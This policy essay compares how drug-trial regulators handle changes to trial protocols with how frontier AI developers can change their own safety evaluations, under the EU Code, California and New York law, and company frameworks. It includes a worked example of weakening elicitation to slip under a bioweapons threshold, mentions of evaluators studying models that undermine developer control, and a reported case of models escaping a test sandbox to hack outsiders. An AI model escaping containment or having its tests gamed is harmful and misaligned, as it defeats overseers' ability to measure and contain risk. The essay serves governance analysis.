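The best evidence about delay comes from the UK's pilot of Route B, from October 2025 to March 2026. MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications* (2026) reports that sponsors submitted 26 applications, which took 7 days on average. The target was 14 days and the standard limit is 35.

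This suggests that the regulator can handle these changes quickly, but it doesn't show that Route B cuts the wait by 80 percent. The 35 days are a maximum, and should be compared with the average time for similar changes under the old procedure. Sponsors volunteered for the pilot and may have chosen their simplest cases. At most 26 of the 94 registrations led to an application. According to MHRA's *Route B substantial modification pilot*, automatic approval didn't apply during the pilot, because staff contacted each sponsor to confirm the outcome. The pilot therefore tested a fast review by people, while the law now allows the regulator to approve a change based on the sponsor's statement.

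There is much less evidence about mistakes. The regulator's account of the pilot doesn't include how many sponsors chose the wrong route or how many approved changes later caused problems. The regulator can audit Route B applications, and full reviews of a random sample would give a rough error rate. The low rate of withdrawn special protocol assessments doesn't show how common mistakes are either. It may reflect careful reviews, as the FDA believes, but the legal test for withdrawal is also demanding, and the rate excludes flawed agreements that nobody questioned.

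The five-day notice for device trials shows how a finer class of change can go wrong. Congress created it in 1997 to reduce the burden on sponsors, but by 2001 sponsors were using it less than the FDA had expected. Before it existed, sponsors could already make many harmless changes without approval and mention them in the annual report, so for some of these changes the new class meant an earlier deadline and more paperwork. One of the most common problems was that sponsors sent their notices before testing the change, with only a plan for the tests or a promise to do them later, although the rule let them delay only the notification to the FDA.

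## How well does the sorting work, and what would the EU's proposed reform change?

Sponsors complain mostly that approval takes too long. Two other complaints are that sponsors misclassify changes, and that approval doesn't stop researchers from publishing different outcomes from the ones they planned. The European Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, would amend the EU's clinical trial rules along with much else in biotechnology. It would do a lot about delay, add one tool against misclassification and do little about outcome switching.

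### How long do sponsors wait?

EU countries take 113 days on average to decide on a new multinational trial, while most competing regions decide within 60, according to the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025). The EU average is longer than the 106 days the Commission gives as the ordinary limit when reviewers have questions. Extra time for trials of advanced therapies and automatic extensions for deadlines that fall on a weekend may explain part of the difference.

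For modifications, the Commission bases its case on the legal maximum times, which ordinarily range from 49 to 95 days. Actual times could average well below those limits, as they did in the UK's pilot of its faster route.

Review is also only part of the delay. *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact on Clinical Trial Performance* (2024), by Getz and colleagues at Tufts University, found that amendments at large drug companies took an average of 260 days from the company noticing that it needed a change to the last approval. Hospitals in the same trial worked from different versions of the protocol for an average of 215 days, which is bad for the data as well as the schedule. These were international trials, so the figures aren't specific to the EU. But even the EU's longest ordinary review would account for little more than a third of the 260 days.

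Sponsors also can't apply to add a country while a modification is pending. The regulation doesn't expressly bar a second modification during that time, but sponsors generally have to submit changes to the same part of a trial one after another. If two such changes each take the ordinary maximum of 49 days, the second can take effect only after 98 days.

A sponsor can avoid the queue by putting both changes in one application, but only if it knows about both when it applies. Otherwise it must choose between submitting the first change now and waiting to see what else needs changing. Waiting is often better for the sponsor, even when the first change would help participants.

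### How often do sponsors choose the wrong class?

There is no good estimate of how well the sorting works, because reviewers can't count the applications that sponsors wrongly decided not to send. Inspectors can later find a misclassified change in the trial's files, but they visit only some trials and tend to choose the ones that already worry them.

Published inspection findings also mix different problems. In the FDA's summaries of its inspections, failure to follow the investigational plan is regularly among the most common findings at trial sites. This category includes both a nurse forgetting a blood test and a doctor deliberately changing the schedule without asking. Only the doctor's change needed to be classified, and the doctor may never have thought about how to classify it.

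Random checks would give a better answer, though the sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose a sponsor made 1,000 changes without approval and 20 of them were really substantial. An inspector who checked 50 at random would have roughly a one in three chance of missing all 20. With 150 checks, the chance would fall below 5 percent.

The Biotech Act would strengthen inspections in general, though it doesn't require random checks of this kind. Under the Council of the EU's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act (Regulation)* (2026), national authorities would need a supervision system that includes unannounced visits where appropriate. Inspectors from several countries could work together, and their reports would be due within 90 days.

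Another part of the reform would make correct classification more important. A sponsor could keep one core dossier on a drug, including the investigator's brochure, and use it for all its trials of that drug. One country would check changes to the dossier. The sponsor would then decide whether each change also required a substantial modification in each ongoing trial. This would save submitting the same documents for each trial, but a sponsor that underestimated a new risk could make the same mistake in many trials at once.

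### Do researchers report the outcomes they planned?

The outcomes reported in trial articles often don't match the planned ones, even in the best-known medical journals. In late 2015, the COMPare project, led by the doctor Ben Goldacre at Oxford, began checking every trial published over six weeks in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol from before the trial began, and used the entry in a public trial registry if it couldn't find one. It then compared the planned outcomes with those in the article. When they didn't match and the article didn't explain why, the team wrote to the journal.

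In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale, Dale and colleagues reported that 58 of the 67 trials needed a letter. On average, the articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also contained an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that the researchers hadn't declared as new.

All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to declare and explain any change to a trial's outcomes after it starts. They published 23 of COMPare's 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *Annals* published the letters it received, but its editors warned readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate measure of a trial's quality. They said that registry entries can be incomplete or out of date, and that their own staff checked the full protocol.

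The editors had a point about registries. COMPare could find a public pre-trial protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials, so some of the apparent switches may only reflect badly kept registry entries. But the journal's readers couldn't see the other protocols either. If the editors had checked them and found a good reason for a new outcome, the article could have given that reason in a sentence.

In a companion paper, the team analysed the trial researchers' responses. Some researchers thought an outcome chosen after the trial began still counted as planned in advance. Others didn't realise they had to declare changes in the article. So at least some of the misreporting came from confusion about the rules rather than a wish to hide a disappointing result.

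Later work suggests that the problem goes well beyond those six weeks, but its size is uncertain. A systematic review by the TARG Meta-Research Group (2023) combined dozens of studies that compared registered plans with publications. It estimated that anywhere from about a tenth to about two-thirds of studies could have a discrepancy in a primary outcome, depending on the field and the method of counting.

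None of this shows that sponsors broke trial law, because COMPare checked articles against plans and didn't look at what regulators had approved. A sponsor might have had a new endpoint approved and then failed to mention the change in the article. Or it might have left the protocol alone, measured everything as planned and written only about the outcomes that looked good, in which case there was no change for a regulator to approve.

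Somebody therefore has to compare the final report with the plan, however well reviewers handle changes to the plan. Journals could do this before publication if authors had to submit the protocol and its dated amendments. The Biotech Act wouldn't change the basic contents of a modification application, so a sponsor that wanted a new endpoint still wouldn't have to state what it already knew about the results.

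### How much shorter would reviews be?

The proposed limit for a Part I change, one that affects the scientific side of a trial, is 28 days for the report, up to 14 more if reviewers ask questions, and 5 for the national decisions:

28 + 14 + 5 = 47 days.

Under the proposal, the 28 days would run from the date of submission and include the authorities' check that the application is complete. At present, the assessment period starts only after that check, and an incomplete application delays the process by up to 15 days.

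| Step for a Part I change | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| First check of the application | 6 days | 4 days, included in the 28 |
| Sponsor completes the application | Up to 10 days | Up to 4 days, included in the 28 |
| Second check | 5 days | By day 14, included in the 28 |
| Assessment report | 38 days after the checks | 28 days after submission |
| Extra time for questions | Up to 31 days | Up to 14 days |
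| National decisions | 5 days | 5 days |
| **Maximum for a complete application with no questions** | **49 days** | **33 days** |
| **Maximum for an incomplete application with questions** | **95 days** | **47 days** |

In its staff paper on the reform, *European Biotech Act* (2026), the Commission puts the longest wait under the current rules at 96 days, one more than the limits in the regulation add up to. It also says the wait without questions would fall from 64 days to 33, a cut of about half. But the 64 days include the 15 for an incomplete application. For a sponsor that submits a complete one, the wait would fall from 49 days to 33, or by about a third.

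The wait would shorten most for trials of advanced therapies, such as gene therapies. The Commission wants to abolish the extra 50 days for consulting experts on them, and the longest possible wait would fall from 145 days to 47. These are also some of the least familiar treatments, so an outside expert might be most useful for them.

Changes that concern only Part II, such as a new hospital or a new consent form, would need a decision within 28 days of submission, or 42 if the country asks questions. The current maximums are 44 and 90. If a country missed the deadline, the change would still be authorised automatically, so an overworked authority would have less time to review a change before it went through by default.

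Sponsors would also have to work faster, with 7 days to answer questions instead of 12 and 4 days to complete a Part I application instead of 10. A sponsor that missed the 4-day deadline would lose the application and have to start again. A drug company with a regulatory department could probably meet these deadlines, but a university hospital where one doctor handles the paperwork between clinics might not.

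### Where would the saved time come from?

Most of it would come from incomplete applications, from questions and from the other countries' review. In a multi-country trial, the lead country now has 19 days after the checks to draft its report. Under the proposed reform, it would have 21 days from submission. If the application is complete, the lead country would lose a few days at most. If the application is incomplete and the checks take the full 14 days, it would have only 7 days to assess the finished version before its draft is due.

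The other countries would lose more, because the proposal would cut their time to review the draft together from 12 days to 3. The Commission designed the new limits around seven-day periods so that deadlines wouldn't fall on weekends, but a three-day step can't fit that pattern. If the lead country sends out its draft on a Thursday, the three days end on a Sunday.

Countries that aren't leading the review would also have fewer grounds for objecting. Suppose Germany leads the review of the heart drug trial and accepts a dose of 20 milligrams, but Spain's experts think it is too dangerous. Under the current rules, Spain can refuse the change over a safety concern that it raised in time. The proposal would remove safety and data concerns as grounds for refusal. Spain could still refuse if participants would get worse treatment than normal in Spain, or if the change conflicted with certain national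 laws. An ethics committee's negative opinion would also still block the change if the opinion applied to the whole country.

During the three-day review, countries could raise only points that fell under these grounds or that would lead an ethics committee to reject the change. A concern about the higher dose would probably qualify, because an ethics committee might well reject a dangerous dose, but a concern about the statistics might not, even though a weak analysis can waste the whole trial.

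A reasonable argument for this is that twelve authorities that each check the same dose for a few days may do a worse job than one that checks it properly, and every extra objection takes time to answer. The lead country would have to involve its own ethics committee in the scientific review. But a single review has to be good, because fewer people could correct its mistakes. The proposal requires countries to give their authorities and ethics committees enough qualified staff, and lets the Commission check that reviews work as they should. Without that staff, the shorter time limits would mostly make reviews less careful.

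A country that lost the argument could still suspend the trial later, but by then participants might already be taking the higher dose.

### Two applications at once

A new Article 16a would let a sponsor apply for a second modification before receiving a decision on the first. The two modifications would have to concern "distinct and independent aspects" of the application, and the authorities would have to be able to assess them at the same time.

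Suppose the sponsor of the heart drug trial applies to move production of its tablets to another factory, and two days later decides to add a questionnaire about sleep. The questionnaire doesn't depend on where the tablets are made, so reviewers could consider both changes at the same time. The sponsor might then have both decisions within five weeks, compared with 14 weeks under the present limits if one application has to wait for the other.

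The condition matters because two changes can each look safe when reviewers consider them separately. Doubling the dose may be acceptable if participants have a blood test every two weeks, and testing every eight weeks may be acceptable at the old dose. Together, they could leave liver damage unnoticed for nearly two months at a dose more likely to cause it. These changes aren't independent, so reviewers should refuse to consider them in parallel.

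During the first check, the lead country would have only four days to decide whether a parallel application was acceptable. If it didn't answer in time, the application would count as acceptable. The assessors could presumably still reject one of the changes on its merits, but only if they knew about the other. A sponsor could reduce this risk by describing every pending change in each application, and it would make sense for the law to require this.

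The proposal also relaxes the rule on adding countries. Only a pending change to Part I would prevent a sponsor from applying to add one. A sponsor waiting for approval of a new hospital in Kraków, for example, could apply to extend the trial to Portugal.

### A week to demand a full application

The reform would address wrong classification mainly by letting countries overrule the sponsor. Under a new version of Article 81(9), when a sponsor notified a non-substantial change in the EU database, each country concerned would have seven days to order the sponsor to apply for a substantial modification by a deadline set in the order.

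This goes further than the Commission's current guidance on material uploaded to meet a condition of approval. The new text would write the power into the regulation and apply it to any change notified under the article. It would let sponsors make routine changes without waiting and give reviewers a chance to catch mistakes early.

Suppose the heart drug trial counts hospital admissions, and a panel of three doctors decides which were due to heart disease. The sponsor replaces two of the doctors and treats this as a change it only needs to notify regulators about. A German reviewer sees the entry and discovers that the new members work for the sponsor. This could bias the results, so Germany orders a full application.

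The text doesn't require the sponsor to bring back the old panel while reviewers consider the application, so the new members could continue to classify admissions for weeks, and a later refusal might not undo their decisions. Under the general rule, a substantial modification needs prior approval, which suggests that the sponsor should stop using the new panel, but a sponsor could argue that it had classified the change in good faith. Adding a sentence that suspends the change until reviewers decide would remove the doubt.

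A country may also find it hard to act within the seven days. The proposal calls the order a corrective measure, and the regulation's existing article on corrective measures normally requires a country to ask for the sponsor's or investigator's opinion first. They have seven days to give it. If the same procedure applies here, a country that noticed an entry on the second day and then asked for an opinion might receive it after its own deadline had passed. It could avoid this only by asking at once or by showing that it needed to act immediately.

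Countries also wouldn't have to read the entries. In a busy week, nobody might look at the new panel, and it's unclear from the text whether a change that drew no response would count as correctly classified. It shouldn't, because that would reward sponsors for entering awkward changes when nobody is likely to check them, such as just before Christmas. A country could presumably still use its ordinary powers after the seven days, but only on justified grounds.

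The call-in power covers only changes that sponsors notify, which is its biggest gap. A sponsor that misjudged the new panel as trivial, or wanted to hide it, could record the replacement only in its own files, and the authorities wouldn't see it until the next application or an inspection. The power is therefore useful against honest mistakes near the top of the non-substantial class, but weak against sponsors who want to hide a change.

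The reform also doesn't solve the problem of small steps, because its new definition of a substantial modification still doesn't specify which version of the trial sponsors should compare a change with.

### Would faster reviews bring more trials?

Industry wants shorter time limits because sponsors can run their trials elsewhere. Between 2013 and 2023, Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22 to 12 percent, while China's rose from 5 to 18 percent. The Commission expects its trial reforms to increase the number of trials in the EU by 10 to 30 percent. In *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026), it estimates that the additional commercial trials would bring an economic gain of €3.6 billion to €10.7 billion a year.

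The evidence behind this range is thin. The lower figure comes from a study that the Commission itself says is based on limited empirical evidence. The upper figure comes from a survey of 48 sponsors, not all of whom answered every question. Sponsors want the reform, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about it. The range also covers all the trial reforms together, so it doesn't show what faster modifications would achieve on their own.

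Applications for multinational trials may increase even without the reform. In the first quarter of 2026, sponsors submitted 19 more than the baseline, which the Commission calculates would amount to an 8 percent increase over a year. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but growth that began before the reform would make it hard to work out later how much of any increase the reform caused.

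Slow preparation at hospitals may also be a bigger obstacle than approval. Redacción Médica's *La industria farmacéutica ve en la Ley de Biotecnología una palanca* (2026) describes a November 2026 industry study that predicted the reform would speed up the approval of trials but warned that hospitals were slow to start them. If a hospital takes months to prepare, cutting a few weeks from the review helps less than the legal limits suggest.

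Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that a large majority of health ministers supported speed and simpler rules when they first debated the regulation on 16 June 2026, but also asked to keep high standards of safety, quality and data protection. These aims conflict most clearly in the three-day review. Austria, Hungary and Slovakia asked for more caution at the same meeting, but they were objecting to a fast procedure for genetically modified micro-organisms in a separate directive.

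### Where does the proposal stand?

As of early December 2026, the regulation is still a proposal, so the present limits apply. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on a text before it can become law.

At their June meeting, the ministers agreed on a position only for the accompanying directive, which doesn't affect modifications to drug trials. National officials planned to discuss the trial rules on 9 and 10 July, and the Council of the EU (2026) gave them until 17 July to propose amendments to the articles discussed. The articles on the agenda mainly concerned new trials, not modifications. The Commission was also due to report on FAST-EU, a pilot testing faster reviews of new multinational trials. The pilot's results should give some idea of whether national authorities can meet shorter time limits, though a modification is usually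 less work to review than a new trial.

In Parliament, the public health and industry committees have the main responsibility. Members have proposed at least 857 amendments to the draft report by Vytenis Andriukaitis and Wouter Beke, judging by the numbering in the Publications Office of the EU's *AMENDMENTS*. CPME, which represents Europe's national medical associations, has also suggested changes in its *Proposed draft amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a Biotech Act regulation* (2026).

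Much of the political argument is about another part of the bill, which would extend intellectual property incentives for a small number of biotech products. EU Reporter expects battles over this. The dispute has nothing to do with clinical trials, but it could delay the new limits for modifications.

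## What rules already apply when an AI developer changes how it tests a model?

AI developers also face rules about changing their tests, but these mostly require notice after a change rather than prior approval. The rules cover company-wide frameworks much better than evaluation plans for particular models. The largest developers each have a framework, which sets out the dangers they test for, the thresholds that matter and the safeguards that should follow. An evaluation plan goes into far more detail, such as how many attempts the model has at each question. A developer usually has to tell somebody when it raises a threshold in its framework, but often doesn't have to when it gives the model fewer attempts.

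### Notice under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The European Commission lets companies rely on the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with those duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company that signs must write a framework with measurable risk tiers, at least one of which its model hasn't reached. It can then change the framework, including the tiers, without asking anyone. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Within five business days of confirming the update, the company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models,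 unredacted access to the updated framework.

This is what clinical trial law calls notice. It resembles the EU's Article 81(9) procedure, but it sets a deadline in days and covers every update, including those that would need prior approval in a drug trial.

The Code requires a new version of the framework to be "state-of-the-art", and the company must justify why its criteria keep the risks acceptable. A company that deleted its biological weapons tests would probably break the Code even if it sent the AI Office a complete changelog. But the AI Office would learn of the deletion only after it had taken effect.

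A company must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that its staff aren't following it. A serious incident with a similar model at another company can provide such grounds. The reassessment must list any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, much as trial investigators document deviations from the protocol.

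### What the AI Office learns about one model

The Code also requires the company to give the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It also describes how testers ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities, and it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

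This is the closest thing to an evaluation plan in the Code, but the company writes it after testing. The Code does not require a company to send the AI Office a detailed test plan beforehand, so if the company changes its tests halfway through, the AI Office has no earlier plan to compare with the report.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead, but need not include the full account of the tests. A model could then be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office knew how many attempts the model had at each question.

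After release, the company must update the report if something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. A material improvement in testing methods is one such ground. For example, if researchers find a much better way to draw out a model's abilities, the old results may no longer be reliable. The company should finish such an update within a "reasonable" time and then has five business days to share it. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

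The Code is stricter when the company deliberately changes the model itself, for instance through more training, and the change undermines the safety case. The company must then complete a new risk assessment and update the report before it makes the changed model available. It still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable and doesn't need anyone's approval to go ahead.

### Publication in California and New York

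California relies more on public disclosure than the EU does. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says "large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue and notes that the comparable EU disclosures go directly to regulators.

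Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. The law doesn't define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so developers classify their own changes, as trial sponsors do. They have even less guidance than sponsors, because there are no examples like those in the US drug rules.

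Because a developer has 30 days to publish its reasons, it could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 3 March that would have failed the old one, and explain the change on 31 March. The law separately requires a transparency report by the time of release, with a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. A careful reader might notice the new threshold in that report, but the justification could come four weeks later.

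New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach to frameworks, including the requirement that developers publish and justify material changes within 30 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but developers won't need that office's approval to change a framework.

Both laws make the developer's reasons for a change public, which the EU Code doesn't guarantee. Academics, journalists and rival companies can then criticise a bad justification. But this applies only to changes to the framework, and only to those the developer decides are material.

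### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

The AI Act and EU trial law both use the term "substantial modification", but with quite different meanings. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, it is a change to an AI system, after it goes on the market or into use, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose.

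Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider had determined the changes and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices use the same idea.

These provisions cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not general-purpose models as such. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a leading model, the tool may be high-risk, but that doesn't let anyone control how the model's developer tests it for biological weapons risks. The provisions also concern changes to the product, so a developer that replaces half its tests but leaves the model alone hasn't modified the system.

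Providers of many high-risk systems do the conformity assessment themselves. For others, including many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body does it and can refuse a certificate. This power covers few of the tests that matter for the most capable models.

### How companies change their own frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a company can change on its own authority. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to pause training or hold back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and introduced regular Risk Reports, in which the company presents its evidence on its models' dangers.

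The previous version set out how to change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, would propose a change, and the board would approve it. The board first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The company promised to publish the new text and a log of the changes before the new text took effect. This was more notice than California requires, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance had a vote.

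Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could become less safe. The argument is serious, because a pause by one company might do little except give the lead to a competitor with weaker safeguards. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has most reason to withdraw the promise. An independent reviewer could have judged the argument before the change took effect. In the EU, a trial sponsor that wanted to delete its criteria for stopping a trial early would ordinarily need approval first, however good its reasons.

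Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and then the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make such an adjustment somewhat more predictable, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

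The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a review at least once a year, and sooner if Google DeepMind has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is inadequate or that the company isn't following it. That condition is close to the wording of the EU Code. Google DeepMind can then revise the dangers the framework covers, its thresholds or its testing methods, and it doesn't need an outside body's agreement either.

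### Changing the plan for one model

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can solve laboratory problems that would help somebody make a dangerous virus. Its framework sets the threshold at 60 percent of the problems. The model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and the plan gives it ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and one success is enough, its expected score is

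1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

That is above the threshold, so the developer has to add safeguards. It could avoid this by raising the threshold to 70 percent or by allowing only one attempt per problem. Allowing only one attempt would cut the expected score to 10 percent and distort the result far more than raising the threshold would.

Raising the threshold changes the framework. Under the EU Code, the developer sends the AI Office the new version and a changelog within five business days of the version's confirmation. In California, the developer must publish its reasons within 30 days if the change is material, which this one surely is.

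Unless the framework specifies the number of attempts, cutting it changes only the plan for one model, and California's rule on modifications doesn't apply. Under the Code, the developer has to describe its elicitation in the Model Report and include all results relevant to understanding the risks. If it had already run the test with ten attempts, the report should therefore include the 65 percent result. If it changed the plan before running anything, the report could contain only the 10 percent result, with a note that the model had one attempt. A good reviewer would see that this was weak elicitation. The Code requires state-of-the-art tests, so the AI Office could object, but probably only after the model was on sale.

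A detailed framework therefore gives a developer more duties than a vague one. Changing the number of attempts may require a public justification if the framework specifies ten, but a developer that promises only "appropriate" elicitation can choose one attempt or a hundred without amending the framework. Trial law largely avoids this problem by requiring a detailed protocol for each trial, at least in the later phases.

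### What the outside evaluators agreed to

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to the terms quoted by the journalist Sizov (2026). Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

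Other METR reviews from the same autumn had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

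OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluations of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and the agreements differ in how much that scope can change during the work.

METR has the most freedom over its methods. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run and revise its searches and elicitation experiments as it learns more. METR can therefore replace a weak test with a better one without asking, if it stays within the agreed access and resources.

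Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

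At OpenAI, an evaluator that wants to examine more asks the developer for permission, whereas in a drug trial the sponsor asks the reviewer for permission to change the plan. Some control is reasonable, since evaluators could expose trade secrets or customers' data. But an evaluator that finds something alarming just outside its scope may need OpenAI's consent to investigate it.

Apollo Research has six people and four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas to examine, from training to internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In a public report, Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm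 something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

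OpenAI's principles for assessors allow the company time to fix problems before the findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The EU Code allows something similar for evaluators who study a model after its release, but ordinarily limits the delay to 30 business days. Without some limit, a developer could keep a criticism of its tests private until it had replaced the model.

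### Can anyone outside refuse a change?

None of these evaluators has a published right to stop a developer from changing its own tests. They can criticise the change, and sometimes that works.

METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended a larger survey with better questions and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR published its review of the original version alongside an updated one, so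 readers can see its original objections.

A reviewer and a developer can also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the terms METR describes, it could publish this view but couldn't make the decision for Anthropic.

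OpenAI's closest equivalent to a reviewer with a veto is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can halt a model's release, hear evaluators' complaints about access and redactions, and receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Its independence from management is valuable, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it isn't an outside reviewer the way a drug regulator is.

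Governments have more power, though they mostly use it after a developer has made a change. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding information, gaining access to a model or ordering a recall. If a developer weakened its tests and released a dangerous model, the Commission could act against the model, but it has no procedure for refusing the new tests beforehand.

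| Change | What the developer must do | Treatment | Can an outsider refuse it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any update to a framework under the EU Code | Give the AI Office access within 5 business days of confirming it | Notice | No |
| A deliberate change to a released model that undermines its safety case, under the Code | Complete a new assessment before making the change available, then share the updated report | Notice, after self-assessment | No |
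| A material change to a framework in California, and in New York from 2027 | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days | Public notice | No |
| A substantial modification of a high-risk system under the AI Act | Carry out a new conformity assessment | Approval or self-assessment, depending on the system | Only if a notified body does the assessment |
| A change to one model's tests before release | Describe the tests actually used in the Model Report, if the Code applies | Mostly a record | No |

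These rules look most like the American system for drug trials, but without an IRB that has to approve each change first. An emergency exception would be of little use because developers can already change a test without waiting for approval.

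## Which changes to an agreed AI evaluation plan deserve which treatment?

If a developer and its reviewers agree on an evaluation plan before testing, they also need to agree on how to handle changes to it. The EU's definition of a substantial modification is a good starting point because it covers people's safety and the reliability of the data, which both matter in AI testing. But it needs adjusting, because most AI tests have no participants to protect and a developer can often run a test many times before telling anyone.

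### Adapting the EU definition

Under an adapted version, a change to an agreed plan would need approval first if it was likely to have a substantial effect on either of these:

- the safety of people exposed to the model, during testing or after its release
- the reliability of a result on which a decision rests.

The first part covers testing because a test can itself endanger outsiders. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. A change that loosened a model's isolation during testing should therefore need approval, even if it made the results more realistic.

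The second part is narrower than the EU's. A developer may run dozens of tests for research alone, and reviewers don't need to approve changes to a test that no decision depends on. A developer could abuse this by relabelling an important test as research, so reviewers should treat relabelling a test the same way as dropping it.

Reviewers also need to know whether anybody has seen results, as they do when a drug trial switches its endpoint. This matters even more in AI testing because the developer has the model on its own computers and can try a test in many forms, while blinding often keeps drug companies from seeing how a trial is going.

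The way an experiment is set up can determine its result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 variations of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a person's estimate to drift towards a number they have just seen. The results showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on the model, the instructions and other details. A researcher who had tried every variation could have published whichever result they preferred.

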